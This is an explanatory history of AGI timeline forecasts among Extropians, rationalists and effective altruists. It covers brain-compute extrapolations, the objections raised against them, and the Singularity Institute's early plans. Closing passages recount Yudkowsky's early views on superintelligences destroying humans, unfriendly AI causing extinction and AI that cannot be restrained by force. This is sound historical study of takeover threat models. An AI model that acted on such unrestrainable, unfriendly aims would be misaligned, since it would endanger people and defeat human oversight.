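# Early AGI timelines in the rationalist and existential-risk communities and their effect on priorities

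## Who discussed the arrival of AGI, and what is a timeline?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. From the 1990s to about 2017, a few overlapping online and research communities argued about when such a machine would arrive. Many of their members believed that machines smarter than people could transform human life or end it, so the expected date affected what they should do in the meantime. They called a person's estimate of that date a "timeline".

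In the 1990s and early 2000s, typical estimates for the arrival of AGI fell between about 2005 and 2030. By around 2010, they had moved to between 2040 and 2080. They moved earlier again once deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, began to succeed.

### From the Extropians to effective altruism

The oldest of these communities was the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. According to *The Subculture*, it produced a bimonthly newsletter, held conferences and ran an email list, a novelty at the time. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 256,000 messages from 20 years. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More named as participants the philosopher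 Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young self-taught writer on AI. The economist Robin Hanson was another participant.

Yudkowsky thought that most people could not reason coherently about technology several "shock levels" beyond what they already knew. He started a separate mailing list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), for those who could. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. A member who followed Yudkowsky there from the Extropians recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that AGI was the big subject, and that an important question was whether it would be safe by default or, as Yudkowsky argued, dangerous.

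That July, Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute acknowledges in its own history that its first aim was to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. It turned to the safety of such AI after Yudkowsky concluded, some time between 2000 and 2003, that a superhuman machine would not automatically share human values. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate venture, then acquired the conference and the brand, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

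Bostrom took a more academic route. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that one of his earliest hires, Anders Sandberg, was a fellow Extropian. FHI's first large project concerned the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, places the turn to AI after 2009. That year Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and closed in April 2024.

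From November 2006, the blog Overcoming Bias brought together people from the two institutes. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it, and its theme was how to form accurate beliefs despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and similar failings. Sandberg counts the blog as part of FHI's outreach, whereas *Timeline of the rationality community* credits Hanson, who was himself an FHI research associate, with starting it and lists Bostrom among the early contributors. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, and seeded it with daily essays, which *A brief history of LessWrong* credits with attracting a large readership. In this report, "rationalists" means the people who gathered around the two blogs.

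AI was part of the blogs' purpose even when the posts were about probability or self-deception. *History of Less Wrong* traces the blogs to Yudkowsky's frustration on SL4, where he had tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. He withdrew to work on AI safety directly but made less progress than he wanted, so he set out to teach the reasoning skills he thought future safety researchers would need.

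Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it, also took shape in Oxford, around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord worked at FHI. Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination": the effective altruists took up existential risk, and FHI began choosing research topics by how much difference its own work would make. Open Philanthropy, the movement's most important funder for this history, made grants to MIRI and became FHI's biggest donor. It dates the start of its work on AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

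The rationalist and existential-risk communities shared enough members to affect the evidence about timelines. Luke Muehlhauser directed MIRI from 2011 to 2015 and then studied AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. In a 2016 review, he sorted 65 published predictions of human-level AI by origin. Eighteen came from what he called a "relatively tight-knit group" of 1990s futurists, who met on lists such as the Extropians' and SL4 or kept in regular touch with people who did. Another 23 came from a single series of interviews, most of which appeared on LessWrong. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection. Muehlhauser rightly warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in it. Several of these forecasters had been reading one another for years, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would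 be.

### What is supposed to arrive

"AGI" became common only in the 2000s; earlier writers usually said "human-level AI". Neither term specifies a test. Muehlhauser's *What is AGI?* (2013) considered four: passing for human in conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree as an enrolled student, and doing the jobs people are paid to do. A machine might pass one of these tests many years before another.

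Expert polls tend to use a version of the employment test called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller defined it as AI that can do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. Because "most" and "typical" are open to interpretation, Muehlhauser (2015) gave a numerical definition in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* His HLMI must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after at most six months of training, and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He pointed out that someone interested in unemployment would want a different threshold, perhaps 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask only about a few skills, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, but require performance at the 90th percentile and ignore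 the price. Each definition gives a different timeline, and Muehlhauser complained that forecasters rarely said which one they meant.

Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI and means an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. The idea is older than any of these communities. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

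"Singularity" is the most slippery of the terms. In these circles it usually meant the moment when smarter-than-human intelligence appears and change becomes extremely fast or unpredictable, but people reached that moment by different arguments. Writing on the blog of what is now MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky separated three schools:

- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself and follows smooth curves, so one can predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's main example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil.
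- Event horizon: nobody can predict what happens after minds smarter than ours exist. This was the original sense, from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who coined the term.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter minds design still smarter minds, in a feedback loop that runs very fast. Yudkowsky placed Good and himself here.

He observed that the strong versions contradict one another. For instance, a smooth curve that continues past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 conflicts with both of the other views. Old forecasts are hard to interpret because "the Singularity in year X" may refer to a point on a curve of computing power or to the day a particular machine starts improving itself.

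The date that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gives for AGI depends on the definition. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent would handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, his date for "AGI" is either 2028 or somewhere from 2031 to 2034.

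### One person, many years

A person's timeline, in the full sense, is a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive. People commonly summarize it by its mode (the single most likely year), its median (the year by which arrival is as likely as not), or its mean (the average of the possible years, weighted by probability). These coincide if the distribution is symmetrical and has one peak. Beliefs about AGI are seldom symmetrical, because arrival cannot come earlier than now but can come very late, and the long tail of late years makes the mean later.

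For ten years, Legg had predicted human-level AGI in 2025. In December 2009 he set out his beliefs more systematically in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). His mode was still about 2025, but his mean was 2028, and he gave a 90% probability to the years 2018 to 2036. He explained that the mean was later because he gave some probability to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected in the comments that the range was too narrow. He argued that people with comparable knowledge disagreed widely, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before putting 90% on so short a period. This objection would hold even if 2025 were the best single guess. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he conceded that selection bias was likely.

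With a wider distribution the summaries drift much further apart. Suppose that someone in 2010 thinks the wait for AGI has a median of 40 years, and that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (a lognormal distribution). The figures follow from the standard formulas, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
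| Mode | 40 × e⁻¹ ≈ 15 years | about 2025 |
| Median | 40 years | 2050 |
| Mean | 40 × e^(1/2) ≈ 66 years | about 2076 |
| Chance of arrival by 2020 | Φ(ln(10/40)) | about 8% |
| Chance of arrival after 2110 | 1 − Φ(ln(100/40)) | about 18% |

This imaginary forecaster can truthfully say both that AGI is probably decades away and that there is about a one in twelve chance of it within ten years. Anyone who thinks AGI could kill everybody is unlikely to treat that chance as negligible. Muehlhauser's own estimate in 2015 had a similar form, with a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years until HLMI. If he split the remaining 30% evenly between the two ends, he gave HLMI about a 15% chance of arriving within ten years, though he wrote in the same article that he "confidently" expected no HLMI in that time. He called the estimate unstable and added that on another day he might well have answered 15 to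 90 years.

A timeline is also harder to summarize when someone thinks AGI may never arrive. If the forecaster in the table gives "never" a 20% chance and keeps the same distribution for the other 80%, 2050 becomes a conditional median, which assumes that AGI arrives eventually. The unconditional median moves to about 2065, and an overall mean no longer exists. Many polls also ask people to assume that no catastrophe interrupts science.

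The year published for a forecast can also mislead, because it depends on what the forecaster was asked. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects AI forecasts, describes a person who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020. If this person is asked only whether there will be AI in 2060, they say yes, and the collection then shows a prediction for 2060, forty years later than the person's actual estimate.

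### When it arrives and how fast it goes

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its speed is separate from its date, although accounts of this history often confuse the two. Yudkowsky distinguished them in a recorded 2009 conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* quotes. He expected somebody to build an AI able to improve itself at some point in the next one to ten decades, and was emphatic that it would then "foom" upward into superintelligence. Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics didn't rule this out, but he thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate and said the time scale was their main disagreement.

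Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to pull ahead suddenly by improving itself, while Hanson expected growth that was very fast by historical standards but more gradual and spread across many projects. Neither position implies a particular year for AGI. In a later interview, Legg combined an early date with a comparatively slow transition, putting at least three years between minimal and full AGI.

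The choice of threshold also affects how fast progress appears to be. By the time a machine matches people in the last few occupations on Muehlhauser's list, it will probably be far better than people at most of the others. An observer who waits for the strict version of HLMI may therefore see human-level AI and something close to superintelligence arrive almost together, even if every underlying ability has improved steadily for decades.

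## Why did futurists of the 1990s expect superintelligence by about 2030?

The futurists of the 1990s reasoned mainly from trends in computer hardware. They estimated how many operations the human brain performs each second, projected when computers would reach that speed if historical growth continued, and assumed that suitable software would follow soon after. The method was older than the Extropians. Of the forecasts that Muehlhauser reviewed, only three were published between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolated computing power. Two of them came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose figures the futurists of the 1990s later used.

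*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) is the fullest worked example. It outlines a case for believing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. Bostrom wrote the essay in 1997 and added four postscripts comparing it with later events, the last in 2008.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Bostrom used a high estimate and a low one. For the high estimate he multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the signals per second at each synapse, and the bits of information in each signal:

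10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

His result was 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, which suggests a lot of redundancy.

The low estimate, from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already learned to imitate. According to Moravec, the human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. As a check, Moravec compared this figure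 with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of this power when it evaluated chess moves, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain used only about a thirtieth of its power effectively at chess. The check adds little, because he had no separate evidence for that efficiency.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. The number of doublings it needed is the base-2 logarithm of the brain estimate divided by that speed. Moore's law, the observation that computing power grows exponentially, had a doubling time of 18 months in the version Bostrom used, though recent data suggested 12. Counting from December 1997 gives these dates:

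| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 to 2024 |

His later pair of dates evidently comes from the unrounded product. The difference is small. The argument is attractive because, under exponential growth, even a large error in the brain estimate moves the date only a little. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, which adds only ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years. If Bostrom had missed a further factor of 100, the date would be another 7 to 10 years later.

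These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had equally powerful machines, which takes his latest date to 2034, roughly the end of the "first third" of the century. Moravec used the same 10¹⁴ figure but based his forecast on cost. He argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of actual people were available. Humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

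Bostrom was more careful about Moore's law than the table suggests. He thought it had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and that later forecasts would have to rest on what was physically feasible, with wider uncertainty about dates. He therefore trusted the extrapolation from 1997 only until about 2012, and the whole range for his high estimate falls after that.

### Where would the software come from?

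A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Bostrom put little hope in projects such as CYC, whose staff had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules by hand. He proposed instead to copy the way brains learn, which required a fast enough computer, a stream of sensory input (which cameras and microphones could easily supply), the brain's learning rules, and a suitable initial structure for the network.

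Bostrom worried most about the brain's initial structure, because copying the brain could take a very long time if each human ability depends on its own intricate inborn circuitry. He argued that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most high-level processing, instead begins as fairly general-purpose tissue. When researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom inferred that a few learning rules, perhaps only two or three, might account for most of what the cortex becomes.

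His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need "something like fifteen years", until about 2012, to find those rules. By this he meant learning enough of the brain's basic principles to use them in a computer, not understanding the brain completely. In support, he pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that better instruments were on the way. Both facts suggest that progress would be quick, but they don't show how much was left to discover. He also wrote that backpropagation, then the usual way of training artificial neural networks, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Deep learning later used it to train vastly larger networks.

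Bostrom also explained why earlier AI researchers had been badly wrong. He argued that the computers of the 1970s had about the power of an insect's nervous system, so the early projects could not have succeeded whatever their software. He took from Moravec an explanation of why even visible progress had stalled. Computing became cheaper, but the money for it fell just as fast. AI researchers went from ten-million-dollar machines in the 1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s, but still worked at about a million instructions per second throughout. Bostrom blamed the failure on hardware, and since human-equivalent hardware was now in sight, he concluded that this obstacle would soon be gone.

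This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the early failures prove AI impossible, but it is much less useful for forecasting. If the old machines were too weak for any program to succeed, we can learn almost nothing from their failure about how hard the right program is to write. It gives no reason to expect either a long or a short delay over software, and hardware may have been only one of several obstacles.

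Bostrom thought superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. Even without better software, the AI would run twice as fast each time hardware speed doubled, and within a few doublings it would be a "weak superintelligence", with human abilities at much greater speed. AIs could also copy learned skills from one another and help design better AIs.

### What happened when the hardware arrived

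For several years the postscripts supported the argument. In October 1998 Bostrom reported that the US government had ordered a machine for 2000 that would perform 10¹³ operations per second, which was on trend or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was moving somewhat faster than he had expected, and that software progress was harder to quantify.

By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, passing Moravec's figure for the brain within Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008. The top supercomputer speed had doubled about every 13 months since 1997, close to the faster of Bostrom's two rates. Yet Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also noted that researchers on a new project, Blue Brain, wanted to simulate neurons in much finer detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per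 second, around a hundred times Bostrom's own high estimate.

In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to critics in the journal *Futures*, written between the second and third postscripts, had defended the looser claim that the chance of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years was substantial and deserved serious attention.

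The events of 2005 did not refute the essay, because Bostrom had allowed a decade for such machines to reach AI researchers and had set 2012 as his date for the neuroscience. Moravec's figure also assumed very efficient programs that imitate the combined work of a thousand neurons at a time, which nobody knew how to write. But the calculable part of the argument had proved almost exactly right, and Bostrom could not point to any way in which it had brought AGI closer. The date of AGI depended on the guess about software, and he had no trend in software to extend.

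### The same years from other people

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared "before 2005 or after 2030". He named exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such things within thirty years. I. J. Good's forecasts, for instance, support Platt's point. In 1962 Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

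Vinge's range, often read as a forecast of AI alone, covers four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become self-aware, large networks that do so together with their users, people closely linked to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based the date largely on the hardware trend. He expected the software to be "a tricky process", so he thought self-aware machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

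Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the hardware in about ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he still thought ten years could close the gap between computers and the brain, which he put at a factor of a million. By the mid-1980s he had given up on a giant project. He now put the brain at 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and lowered the price to $1,000. The date hardly moved, because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster. His 1998 article gives the 2020s, and his later summary of the same work gives about 2030.

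Ray Kurzweil extrapolated similarly in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's raw capacity by about 2020 and machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

These forecasters drew on one another's figures. Vinge cited an earlier estimate by Moravec, and Bostrom took his low figure from him. In March 1998 Bostrom posted a notice of Moravec's article to the Extropians list (Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*). If the retina is a poor guide to the brain, several of the dates shift together. More importantly, all of these forecasters assumed that the software would be ready at about the same time as the hardware, or fairly soon afterwards.

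Yudkowsky at first argued from hardware trends but later largely dropped that argument. By September 1998, his essay "Staring into the Singularity", first written in 1996, included a passage in which computers reach human equivalence around 2035 "at the old rate of progress". He then supposed that these computers take over improving computers and double their speed in two years. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time, but only one year of ordinary time, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computing power would become infinite four years after human equivalence.

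Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic, and it was not his real reason for expecting the Singularity. He wrote that he believed it would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it". Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians that he thought he could have a superhuman AI running "inside of five years", given computing power equal to one human brain and a research effort the size of the Manhattan Project. With much less computing power he would need perhaps ten years, and a substantial fraction of the existing Internet would be enough. On this view, the world had had enough hardware since 1996 and still needed somebody to work out the design.

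This made his dates the earliest of the group. In 2001 he expected an AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The quotation appears in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post that deliberately collects his poor predictions, so its examples are not a fair sample of his record. The prediction is, however, consistent with what he had told the Extropians three years earlier. He also feared that somebody would misuse advanced nanotechnology before superintelligence arrived, which gave him a reason to want an early date.

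### What the doubters said

Some of the best objections came from inside the same circle. Hanson wrote in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (March 1998) that Moravec's article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but he asked why anyone should believe that progress in AI follows hardware. Moravec's examples were chess, vision, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would help in Moravec's fields but do little for the rest of intelligence.

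Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the power available to a typical researcher, one could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec responded with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have a workstation that runs 100 million instructions per second, human-level AI needs a million times that power, and the price of computing halves every year. The hardware is ready in year 20. If the same budget pays for half as many researchers with machines twice as powerful, it is ready in year 19, and with only ten researchers, in year 14. Moravec did not recommend this, because he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in that time.

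Moravec conceded a good deal with that answer, because if AI needs a great amount of trial and error, its date depends on how much, and he had no figure for it. Hanson replied that the model left out how many trials AI would take and how the number of researchers and the speed of their machines affected the rate of success. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

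Others in the same exchange questioned the numbers. Sandberg called the retina a very uncertain guide because it is thin, flat and highly specialized, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His own rough estimate, based on groups of about a hundred neurons and the links between them, was 10¹⁶ operations per second. Moravec answered that volume was a better basis than counting neurons or their signals, and that the retina could just as easily have made his estimate too high. The dispute changed the predicted date by at most ten years. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, argued from the opposite side that reprogrammable chips might already supply enough computing power cheaply. In that case, he joked, human-level AI was "merely" a small matter of programming, which illustrates Hanson's point.

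A much larger estimate of the hardware needed would have undermined the forecast more. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's view that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, and that computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, closing that gap would take 33 to 50 years. Vinge thought the Singularity might then never come, because chip designs would become too complex for people to manage without the help of intelligent machines, and the hardware trend would flatten.

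Later in 1998 Hanson tried to get the community to examine Vinge's idea properly. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, says he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list for two weeks in September. Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Vinge had reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress went on for "another few years", and that the resulting progress would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim includes a testable date, and Hanson concluded that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions about timing. When Yudkowsky said that many technologists shared his own view, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked why he could find no coherent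 published analysis of it.

Hanson based his own estimate of when rapid change would come on economic growth. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that historical trends pointed to a switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half, unless some new technology raised the return on investment enough to bring it forward. In the list debate, he observed that computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the general rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney answered that there might still be too little computing power in the world to make a difference, and that computers would outweigh human brains within a few decades. He may have been right, but then the growth figures of the 1990s could not have counted against the forecast. Alexander Chislenko, another participant, suspected that people always fix on whichever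 trend is about to peak. Vinge agreed that this happens, but thought that computing power objectively deserved special attention because of its likely link with superhuman intelligence.

Vinge himself had doubts. In his reply to the commentators, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why no Singularity had occurred. He thought the most likely explanation was a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. He did not claim that the rule was true, but if it were, exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear gains in what computers could do, and every extrapolation from hardware to intelligence would fail. When he ranked the possible futures that September, he put a very sudden takeoff first. Second was a future with no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage such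 complex software. He suggested watching how programmers worked over the next ten or fifteen years. If they went on engineering large systems piece by piece, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, but if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods to exploit very powerful hardware, the Singularity was probably on its way.

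## What did the Singularity Institute do while it expected AI by about 2010?

In its first years the Singularity Institute tried to design a superhuman AI and to find people who could build it. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive even sooner. He thought people would turn it into a weapon almost at once and might kill everyone. The institute's first deadline was based more on his forecast for nanotechnology than on his forecast for AI.

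### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wanted speed before he had a strategic argument for it. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a notice announcing his essay "Staring into the Singularity", offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" On the first day of 2000 he published a full strategy. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, argued as follows:

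1. If nobody intervenes, nanotechnology will probably arrive by about 2010.
2. Powerful organizations will rush to build weapons with it. The features of nuclear weapons that discouraged their use will be missing, and the resulting war could end all human life.
3. The world cannot stay as it is. Either people destroy themselves or they create minds better than their own.
4. A superintelligence would have enough power to prevent the catastrophe.
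5. At the current rate AI will arrive in about 2020, which is too late.
6. Money and effort can bring AI forward by ten years or more. They cannot do the same for uploading (running a person's brain as software), which is not due until 2040.

He concluded that somebody should build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These years were deadlines, and he wrote that they were not the most likely dates. For forecasts he used "CRNS time" ("Current Rate No Singularity"), the date when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies came first. His CRNS date for AI was 2020. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives a similar date, 2021, for the hardware calculation in his 1996 essay.

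He interpolated a probability distribution for the arrival of nanotechnology from experts' guesses. He gave a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020, and a 50% chance by 2012. After news of technical breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier.

Yudkowsky was much less precise about how nanotechnology would lead to extinction. He admitted that he had trouble picturing how the world would descend into war. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through, what each would make possible, or how long each would last. He still treated this war as the main deadline.

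Yudkowsky's rule for choosing between actions was to compare how each would change the probabilities of different futures. In his example, one action gives a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, and another gives a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of the Singularity. He did not say which is better, and that depends on how good the remaining futures are. Suppose the Singularity is worth 1, war is worth 0, and the remaining futures are worth v on average. The first action is then worth 0.5 + 0.2v and the second 0.45 + 0.35v, so the second is better if v is more than one third. If the world cannot stay as it is, the remaining futures only postpone the outcome, and v is the chance that they end well. Someone who thinks humanity would use extra time wisely should therefore accept a somewhat lower chance of an early Singularity to reduce the risk of war. Yudkowsky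 saw little value in waiting, and wrote that humanity could not be picky about what kind of Singularity it got.

### From an AI industry to a small team

Yudkowsky planned to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in game-playing and chip design.

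Yudkowsky set out his own design in "Coding a Transhuman AI", whose first version dates from 1998. The design divided the AI's mind into modules, one for each domain. Each module would represent the objects in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts served a purpose, and invent new designs. The most important domain was computer code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel, because people have no "codic cortex" to process code as the visual cortex processes images. He argued that an AI with a built-in sense for code would be a better programmer and could apply that skill to itself.

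In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so he proposed starting an industry. Volunteers would write a free, open-source AI toolkit, and companies would adopt it because it made their software cheaper to write and debug. The companies' improvements would go back into the toolkit until it was good enough for a seed AI. A new nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final project. Yudkowsky guessed that the institute needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

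The plan also included a programming language called Flare. It would represent programs, data and the state of a running program in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach new labels to anything. Yudkowsky thought this was closer to how people think, since we constantly note arbitrary facts about things. He had worked backwards from seed AI to find a series of useful products that would lead to it, and Flare came near the beginning. He had half a megabyte of notes on the language but no finished design.

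He also prepared for losing the race. He proposed designing self-sufficient space stations in advance, so that some people would survive a nanotechnological war. He also proposed designing a "brute-force" seed AI and keeping it ready for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He thought the seed AI would be the most effective preparation.

The institute began work in July 2000 and abandoned its plan for an industry that summer. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the strategy obsolete on 1 September. He now expected a private research team to develop the seed AI in three stages, without open-source volunteers, though within the previous nine months he had considered the task too big for any single project. He explained that a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" had improved his understanding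 and that the job might take fewer resources than he had thought. The improved design was only on paper, and he did not point to a working program that supported it.

Work on Flare continued for a while after the change. The institute launched its development in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes part of the foreword to the documentation, which includes a promise to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". The institute cancelled the project in 2003.

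By April 2003 the institute mainly needed people. That month Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that it was looking for an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality, a plan that probably grew into the essays that later drew readers to LessWrong. On a recruiting page, "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", he described a tradeoff among the depth of the theory, the length of the project, and the number and intelligence of the people working on it. Because he believed his theory was deep, he expected to need very few people, but they had to be brilliant. He wrote that he knew people who had understood his previous theory on the first try and still lacked the ability to work on the project.

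### From building AI quickly to making it safe

The race argument also depended on the premise that a superintelligence would use its power well. MIRI has since explained that its founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change whether the probabilities of such outcomes were 0% or 90%. He did not think it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

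By the spring of 2001 the institute was treating good values as something that programmers had to design. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed "Friendly AI", his name for AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, among the institute's subjects. He also announced that the institute was beginning to promote the idea to other AI projects. That June, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that most kinds of unfriendly AI could cause human extinction. He rejected any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he thought it would fail in the long term. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

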